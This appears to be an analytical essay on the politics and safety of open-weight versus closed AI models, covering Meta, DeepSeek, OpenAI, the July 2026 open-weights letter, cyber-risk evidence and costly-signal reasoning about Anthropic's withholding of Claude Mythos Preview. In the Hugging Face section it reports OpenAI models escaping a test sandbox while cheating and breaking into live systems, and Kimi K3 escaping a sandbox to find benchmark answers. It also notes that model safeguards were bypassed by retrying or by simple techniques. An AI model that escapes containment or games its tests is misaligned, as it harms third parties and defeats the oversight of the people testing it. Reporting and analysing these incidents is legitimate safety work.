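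Under Llama 2's terms, companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence, which kept the weights from Meta's largest competitors. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected that a model with such restrictions was not open source, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing* recounted.

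Zuckerberg made the full case for openness in July 2024, in a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Much of it was about Meta's own interests. Meta had spent years building apps for Apple's phones under Apple's rules, and Zuckerberg did not want another company to have that power over it in AI. He argued that if many outsiders improved Llama, Meta would always have a good model of its own. He also expected competition to stay so close that publishing any one model would give away little, and wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for labs that sell access to their models.

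These reasons are more believable than a plain appeal to the public good because a reader could check them against Meta's accounts. They also implied that Meta might stop if it began to sell access or built a model far ahead of the rest. In April 2024, Zuckerberg had also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not publish a model if some new ability made that irresponsible, but he did not say which ability or who would test for it.

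Meta's position weakened in 2025. Critics alleged that the training data for Llama 4 contained answers to the tests used to rank models. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then reorganised its AI work, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

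Fortune (2025) gave a commercial reason for withholding models as well as the safety one. Rivals can copy and adapt a powerful open model, which erodes its maker's lead. This had mattered less to Meta while it had no lead and didn't sell access to its models. But Meta now hoped to take the lead, and within a year it had started selling access.

#### The closed model

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. People could use it free in Meta's apps, and a few selected partners got a private preview of the API. Other developers could not buy access, so Fortune (2026) called the model more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta also kept the model's size, design and training data secret. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

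In July Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 and opened a paid public API. This weakened Zuckerberg's old argument that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to its models. API fees were probably still tiny beside Meta's advertising income, but Meta, like other labs that sell access, could now lose sales by giving its models away.

Many software developers had built projects on Llama, and the closed release worried them. Osmani's *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1* collects reactions from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One commenter recalled that Llama had been the face of open AI and was startled by how fast that ended. Another called the decision a major fumble that Meta could still fix. People also praised the low price, and some doubted Meta's test scores, partly because of what had happened with Llama 4.

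Osmani thought the decision was defensible given the pressures of competition, safety and regulation, and planned to use the model for real work. This account is one engineer's selection of forum comments, so it doesn't show how common each view was, but it does show that a programmer could regret Meta's move to a closed model and still adopt that model in the same week.

#### The partial return

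Osmani had suggested that Meta publish a slightly weaker open model beside its closed flagship, and Meta soon did much the same. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop, and said it would also release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's.

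Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, suggested that Meta, whose recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, had other motives: to regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support. Constellation Research, in *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, thought Meta had noticed that businesses wanted control over their models as the cost of using AI rose. Both explanations are consistent with a company releasing weights to catch up with its competitors.

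Meta released the larger model's weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. It reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model had met the thresholds in its own safety framework. Meta had yet to publish a full evaluation report. The licence let many software developers use the model for free but limited commercial use.

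By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Wang said Meta generally did not publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Kitson contrasted this policy with a recent podcast in which Zuckerberg suggested that competitors could create danger by keeping their most powerful models secret.

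The extra safety training is some evidence that Meta took the risk seriously, since it took time and money. But Meta set the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results. Publishing only the second-best model also protects sales of the best one.

The EU's AI Act may have added a small incentive. Kitson pointed out that the Act excuses truly open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. Glimmer, which has a standard open-source licence, looks more likely to qualify than Muse Spark Open, which has commercial limits.

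### DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its best reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering). The licence allowed almost any use, including training other models on R1's output. DeepSeek could offer such generous terms because the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of paid for its research, and because few people outside China had heard of it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had argued in 2024 that secrecy protects a lab only briefly in a fast-moving field, and that a company's lasting advantage is what its staff have learned. On that view, DeepSeek gave away little of lasting value by publishing R1, and the release made it known worldwide.

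Eleven days later, somebody asked Sam Altman on Reddit whether OpenAI would publish some weights. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. People usually quote only the first part, which makes the reply sound like a change of policy. In 2023, Sutskever had called OpenAI's early openness a mistake, which is almost the reverse of Altman's view.

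On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models under a standard open-source licence and its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI kept its flagship models proprietary, so gpt-oss took few sales from the products that funded OpenAI's research. The timing and Altman's remark both suggest that DeepSeek's success prompted the change, but they don't show what OpenAI would have done without R1.

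Alibaba releases the weights of some models and withholds others. In mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which it presented as a match for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but did not release the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. This was less of a reversal than Meta's, because Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while publishing other Qwen models. Software developers who knew that history had no reason to expect the weights, though people who knew Qwen only as an open family might have felt misled.

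Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba started with different policies, but each now publishes capable models and sells or withholds its best. DeepSeek gave away its best model, R1, when it had little income from models to protect.

### The letter of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it. The Trump administration considered sanctions and other measures against Chinese open models.

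Eight days later, 25 companies and organisations asked American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter did not mention China or Moonshot. The signatories argued that open weights let small firms and universities use advanced AI without paying top prices, and that they increase competition among chip and cloud companies as well as labs. They defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

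They also admitted that nobody can recall published weights or easily trace altered copies. They answered that defenders against cyberattacks need strong models too, and that outsiders who examine open models can find faults that a closed lab might miss.

They also argued that open weights keep customers from being locked in to a single supplier. Open weights do protect customers if the supplier raises prices or withdraws a model. But Xu and colleagues' theory suggests that this protection is incomplete, because a firm that has spent two years learning how one open model family behaves will also find it expensive to switch.

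OpenAI and Google signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By 3 August its web page listed more than 270 organisations as signatories. Anthropic was not among them, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only leading lab that had declined.

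| Company | What it sells | Signed the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips that run open and closed models | Yes, at the start |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software; it also owns a large share of OpenAI | Yes, at the start |
| Meta | Advertising, and since July 2026 access to its models | Yes, at the start |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Nothing directly; they invest in start-ups, most of which cannot afford to train large models | Yes, at the start |
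| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and access to closed models; it also publishes some weights | Yes, within days |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and access to closed models; it also publishes some weights | Yes, within days |
| Anthropic | Subscriptions and access to closed models | No |

Most of the first signatories stood to gain from cheap, plentiful models. Commentators quickly attributed the absences to commercial interest too. 吕 wrote on 25 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations that depended on high prices for closed models, and saw OpenAI's refusal to sign as protecting its business. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown.

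Then two of the three, OpenAI and Google, signed the letter without changing what they sold. What a company sells is evidently a poor guide to whether it will sign a letter. Signing committed nobody to publish a model, so both companies could support others' right to release weights while keeping their own best models closed. Their signatures are therefore very weak evidence that they believe in openness.

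Anthropic's refusal drew criticism from investors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, accused the company of trying to "kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, another investor, attributed its reluctance to the threat open weights pose to its business, The Next Web reported.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. In the reply, which Anthropic published, he called models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. He rejected the letter's claims about safety and proposed limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

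Amodei also conceded that a ban would shield American labs from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". The concession makes his reply more candid but can't settle what his motive was, because two of the three proposals would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That Anthropic accepted criticism for its objection is modest evidence that it meant it. A company guarding its sales might have accepted the same criticism, but it could also have signed, as OpenAI did, without losing anything.

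According to 钟 (2026), in *一份联名信撕裂AI圈*, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned the signatories' own motives by asking when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software that ties many programmers to its chips, and when Microsoft would open Windows and Office. Other programmers replied by listing projects that the two companies had already made public. Nvidia relies partly on CUDA to keep its customers, and Microsoft relies partly on Windows and Office, while neither depends mainly on selling access to its own models.

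## Does keeping model weights closed make the public safer?

Anthropic and Nvidia took opposite sides over open weights in July 2026. Commercial interest may explain why, but an argument that suits a company's business can still be correct. The best evidence on whether closed weights protect the public is about hacking, because models improved quickly at it in 2026 and testers can check whether an attack worked. Those results don't automatically apply to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

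### What a lab loses when it publishes weights

According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Dario Amodei has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the same point in more detail in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A lab that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix its safeguards and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this for copies that other people have downloaded.

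Suppose someone discovers a prompt that makes a model explain how to shut down a water company's pumps. If the lab hosts the model, it can block that prompt for every user the same afternoon. Once the weights are published, the lab can still release a corrected version, but an attacker will keep using the old one.

Labs also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training stays in the published weights. AISI warned that people who have the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers didn't need to undo the training, because trying again worked. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

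Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it warned that the model was so good at exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay did not achieve much, since *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

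Fasano and colleagues published this work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But US government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached a similar view of the previous model, GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks, though it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

An older argument for closure, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2017 in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, concerns races between labs. Openness shrinks the leading lab's lead because rivals can copy what it publishes, and a smaller lead leaves less time to make a dangerous system safer. With a lead of two months instead of two years, for example, a lab couldn't stop for six months of safety work and still be first. Bostrom also expected openness to do mostly good in the short term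 and to make it less likely that one group would control advanced AI alone, and he did not conclude that labs should keep everything secret.

### Counting only the added risk

Defenders of open weights reply that listing everything a criminal could do with a model exaggerates the danger of releasing it, since criminals could already do some of those things without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They found that research at the time was too thin to measure this for most kinds of misuse.

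Their method has six steps. An analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it would be without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily people could defend against the extra danger, and states what remains uncertain.

An experiment from October 2026 provides some of the evidence that was missing in 2024. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was, and exploit it in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry gave this task to GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). For six recent Firefox releases, the model built web pages that could read visitors' files without a click. Epoch AI's *Open-weight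 models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per release.

Under the six steps, the threat is theft of files through a browser. Skilled people could already exploit the delay between a fix and its delivery, which is a known weakness. With GLM-5.3, exploiting it takes little effort and much less skill. A closed model might be able to do the same work, but its owner could refuse the request or ban the customer. Mozilla could reduce the extra danger by delivering fixes sooner. It is uncertain how many criminals would try this, because they would still have to lure people to the page.

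Low prices also add to the risk from open models. In AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the labs' advertised prices, the same amount of work would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far into the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

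Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released the model's weights. By then, the weights of GLM-5.3, which had reached a comparable level, had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence of new damage.

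A wave of announcements, which people called "Black October", then revealed critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the prediction, but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it handles software, but not a collapse of public infrastructure.

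A rise in announced flaws can reflect better defence as well as more attacks, because defenders also use AI to find flaws in their own code and announce them. To measure how much GLM-5.3 contributed to attacks, someone would have to trace actual break-ins to the models that attackers used.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, closed models did the kind of damage that people fear from open ones. OpenAI was testing its models in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated. Axios reported that the models, while trying to cheat on the test, broke out of the sandbox, exploited a flaw that had no fix, and entered Hugging Face's live systems.

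OpenAI's closed weights did not protect Hugging Face, because the danger came from OpenAI's own test. The usual argument for closed weights is that they keep models away from people who would misuse them, which doesn't address a lab losing control of a model in-house. But keeping the weights closed did leave OpenAI able to stop and change the models. If the weights had been public, anyone could have run the same models against another company the next day.

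An open-weight model has behaved similarly. Constantin reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. Preventing this behaviour depends on how labs train and contain their models, whoever holds the weights.

The response to the attack gave supporters of open weights a better argument. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack records, but commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. SaferAI had counted the model's compliance with hacking requests as a safety failure, but in this case it helped a victim of hacking investigate the attack.

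This supports the July letter's argument that defenders need strong models too. Nvidia added the same month that defenders must also be able to adapt and run the models themselves, because speed matters most during an attack.

However, the refusals came from the closed models' safeguards, which a lab can relax for people it trusts, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. This helps defenders only if the lab approved them before the attack. A small charity or a foreign hospital may never have applied, and it cannot appeal if the lab rejects its application.

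### The danger of concentrated control

If only a few companies have the most capable models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) summarises a debate in which one side argues that open weights could act as a check on those companies and spread the economic gains more widely. Some evidence supports the economic claim. Two studies cited in the paper found open-weight models available at prices 70% to 90% below those of equally capable closed ones.

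It is much harder to show that open weights prevent abuse of power. The most powerful model usually belongs to a closed lab, so a free model that is some months behind does more to hold down the lab's prices than to limit what the lab can do. A government or company that misused the best model would still have an advantage over everyone else, though a smaller one than if no good open models existed.

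Björkegren also looked at bond yields for signs of what investors expect. Across 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the release of an open one. In theory, yields rise when people see less reason to save, because they either expect great abundance or fear that humanity will not survive. The rise around open releases could therefore reflect hope or fear about open models. Björkegren warned that the data are few and that release dates may coincide with other events that move the market.

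### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that releasing the model would not extend what freely available models could do. Restoring a missing skill is harder than removing a refusal, because the user has to collect suitable material and train the model on it.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

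| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Judged by added risk, the cuts did what Moonshot intended on this test. The model scored just below DeepSeek's, which people could already get, and would have scored above it without the cuts.

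But the cuts reduced the model's successes by only about a tenth. The released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, even though Moonshot had removed the material most directly about attacks. Much of the improvement must have come from the rest of the training. A model that learns to find and fix faults in programs also learns much about exploiting them, and a lab can't remove that knowledge without making the model worse at programming.

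AISI's independent results, published in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), are less favourable to Moonshot. The institute tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than those in its earlier tests. The model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore extended what freely available models could do in these longer attacks. Moonshot's test and AISI's measure different things, and a lab that relies on one test to decide that a release adds no risk may miss a risk that another would reveal.

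### How much time does a lab gain?

If other labs will publish equally capable weights anyway, withholding a model only delays the danger. AISI described the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Estimates of the gap's length differ, partly because they measure different skills and count from different dates.

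AISI compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar hacking ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the gap with an index that combines several hacking tests, compiled by the research group Epoch AI. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the release of a model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score.

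| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | How it is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Between the two models' release dates |
| Barry, October 2026, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Back to when the best closed models stood at the same score |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, general ability | The best at each time since January | 4 months on average | Behind the best closed models on a combined index |
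| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | From Claude Fable 5.1's release to 4 November, when the weights came out |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | From Claude Fable 5.1's release to 3 December |

Raschka's two figures are for the same pair of models. The second is larger only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka also left out closed models that the public could not use, so the figures understate how far ahead the labs are in private.

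The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. An earlier comparison across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that labs can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

If a lab withheld a model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Barry's lag of six to seven months implies that an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between 7 October and 7 November.

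The wait was shorter than Barry estimated. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. Z.ai had planned to publish that model's weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. "Similarly capable" is a looser standard than an equal score on an index, which may explain part of the difference. The starting date may explain more, because counting six to seven months from around the time of Anthropic's announcement gives Barry's estimate of 16 October, while counting from January or February gives the end of August. In any case, past lags are only a rough guide to future ones.

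How much five months helps defenders depends on how quickly they can update their software. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to the withheld model, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A browser updated monthly could receive several rounds of repairs in five months, but a hospital scanner updated once a year might receive none, leaving its old flaws open to the new attacks. Publishing repairs also carries a risk, as the Firefox experiment shows, because attackers can use each one to work out where to look on machines that have not yet received it.

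*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June 2026 that the time gained by withholding a model had already run out. It cited a warning that week from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren was right that restricting one company's model could not keep AI's hacking abilities from criminals for good, but a delay can still prevent harm if defenders use it.

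The same reasoning limits how long a lab can cite danger as a reason to withhold a particular model. Once people can download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little risk. A lab that withheld a model in April and released it in November might have been right both times, so the release would not prove that the warning was false or insincere. If the lab still withheld the model in November, it would need to show that the model remained more dangerous than anything people could download, or admit to another reason, such as protecting its sales.

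Outsiders could more easily judge whether withholding a model's weights makes the public safer if the lab said in advance what would end the restriction, such as an open-weight model matching the lab's own on a named hacking test.

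## When a lab withholds a model and cites safety, can outsiders tell whether that is the reason?

A lab may withhold a dangerous model for a reason other than safety, such as to save computing power or attract attention. Although testers can measure the danger, nobody outside the lab can observe its motive. Outsiders can only ask whether a lab indifferent to safety would have made the same decision. If so, the decision is not evidence that safety was the motive, even if the lab was sincere.

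### Costly signals

Economists call an act that separates the sincere from the insincere a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the theory and looked back on it in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (2002). He asked how the better-informed side of a market can convince the other side. His main example was education, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *A. Michael Spence*.

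An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but can see whether they have a degree. Suppose a capable student can earn the degree with moderate effort, while a weaker one would need years of extra work. If the higher salary is worth the moderate effort but not the extra years, only capable students will earn the degree. The employer can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. If the degree were so easy that everyone earned it, the employer would learn nothing from it.

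CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report of October 2023. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price, in politics, reputation or money, if it fails to keep its word. The report described four kinds:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
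- *Sunk costs* fall at the start, as when a company builds a large testing facility.
- *Instalment costs* fall later, as when a company agrees to let others verify its systems year after year.
- *Reducible costs* fall at the start, but the company can recover them. It might pay to make its models easier to understand, for example, and later win customers that way.

CSET's report used Anthropic's chatbot Claude as one of its examples. Anthropic had an early version in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but did not release it. The report counted the lost revenue as an instalment cost. In a passage that The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes, it argued that by waiting for a competitor to launch something comparable, Anthropic showed that it wanted no part in the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set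 off.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given a similar account. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said the company had feared starting an arms race and that the delay was "very commercially expensive". He has an interest in describing the delay that way. The relevant cost is also the one Anthropic expected in 2022, which was probably much smaller than it looks in hindsight, because nobody knew then how much money a chatbot could make. In Anthropic's favour, the public had not heard of Claude, so the company could expect little praise for waiting.

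The report caused trouble at OpenAI because one of its authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman reprimanded Toner by email and complained that the report put the company at risk during a government investigation, according to a *New York Times* story summarised by Futurism. Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

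The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days. Toner, who then left the board, said the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal when the dispute began, so the paper was at most one cause. But the email shows that the head of a leading lab thought outsiders' opinions of its caution were worth fighting over. A lab that withholds a model may be trying to make outsiders think it is cautious.

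### When does withholding a model reveal the motive?

A little algebra shows when withholding a model is a costly signal. Let R be the reputation a lab gains by withholding the model, C the profit it gives up, and H the value it places on the harm to other people that it avoids, all measured in money. For a lab that is indifferent to safety, H is zero.

An indifferent lab withholds the model if

R > C

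A careful lab withholds it if

R + H > C

Only the careful lab withholds the model when C is between R and R + H. The numbers in the table are invented, with R set to 100 and H to 300.

| Profit given up (C) | Indifferent lab | Careful lab | What outsiders learn about the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Withholds | Withholds | Nothing |
| 250 | Releases | Withholds | The lab is careful if it withholds, and indifferent if it releases |
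| 500 | Releases | Releases | Nothing |

C might be as low as 40 if the lab lacks the computing power to serve many customers and so would have sold little. The careful lab is still sincere in that case, but it can't prove its sincerity by withholding the model. If C is 500, a lab may care about the harm and still find that preventing it costs too much.

Outsiders rarely know C. Suppose they think a lab is equally likely to be careful or indifferent, and C is equally likely to be 40 or 250. A careful lab would withhold the model in either case, but an indifferent lab would withhold it only if C were 40. When outsiders see the lab withhold the model, their estimate of the chance that it is careful rises from one half to two thirds. If the lab could prove that C was 250, they could be certain it was careful. If they learned that C was 40, their estimate would return to one half.

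R also has to include the value of avoiding a scandal, not only praise. If criminals used a new model to shut down a hospital, its maker could lose customers and face lawsuits, which even an indifferent lab would want to avoid. If the lab valued avoiding that scandal at 200, R would rise to 300, and the indifferent lab would withhold the model at a C of 250 too. The more obvious a danger is, the more easily self-interest can explain a lab's caution. For now, the public is just as safe whatever the lab's motive. The motive would matter if nobody could trace the danger back to the lab, because only a careful lab would then have a reason to withhold the model.

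### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and wrote that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gave the model's hacking skills as the main reason. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and described three that programmers had already repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several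 flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Outsiders could check these three flaws by comparing the old code with the repaired version. For many others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document about the flaw. The hash keeps the flaw secret until Anthropic releases the document. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had written the same text in April, but not that the flaw is serious. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, programmers had yet to repair 99% of the flaws, and Anthropic had not reported how many it had validated. So in April, outsiders still had to take Anthropic's word for most of the evidence.

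Anthropic also published test scores. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working attacks on flaws in one version of Firefox in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported these figures and contrasted them with OpenAI's weaker case for withholding GPT-2.

AISI, the British government's testing body, examined Mythos Preview independently. In some of its tests, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6,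 the next best model.

The simulated company network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore did not claim that the model could break into well-defended systems. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network in six of ten.

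AISI's results make it believable that Anthropic feared real harm, but they can't show how much that fear influenced the decision. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out that AISI's task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

Other programmers had noticed AI getting better at finding security flaws before Anthropic's announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or poor until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. The Decoder treated these accounts as independent support for Anthropic. They support the claim that the danger was real, but they also suggest that people could already use other models to find many flaws. If so, withholding Mythos Preview prevented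 only part of the harm that such models can do.

### What did Anthropic give up?

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic said it would add about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

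The company promised the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens received.

The $4 million was a direct cost to Anthropic, but the $100 million in credits probably cost it much less than their face value, since it only had to supply the computing. At those prices the credits would buy 4 trillion tokens of input, and only Anthropic knows what it costs to process that many. The credits might also win customers, because a bank that has spent months building its security checks around one model has a reason to keep paying for it.

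The largest cost would have been the sales Anthropic lost by keeping the model from everyone else. Outsiders can't calculate those losses, but there are two reasons to think they were modest.

DeepLearning.AI's article argued that as long as Mythos Preview outperformed competitors' models, Anthropic had "little to lose" by creating a buzz while it prepared a commercial version. Many customers who wanted something better than Opus 4.6 would still be in the market a few months later, because they could not get a model as good as Mythos Preview elsewhere. The article said the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt." Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but expected that the caution was warranted in this case.

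Some observers also suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model widely, and that serving it would become much cheaper once new chips arrived. If they were right, Anthropic was like the lab that gives up only 40. The high price could mean that the model is expensive to run or that customers have no alternative.

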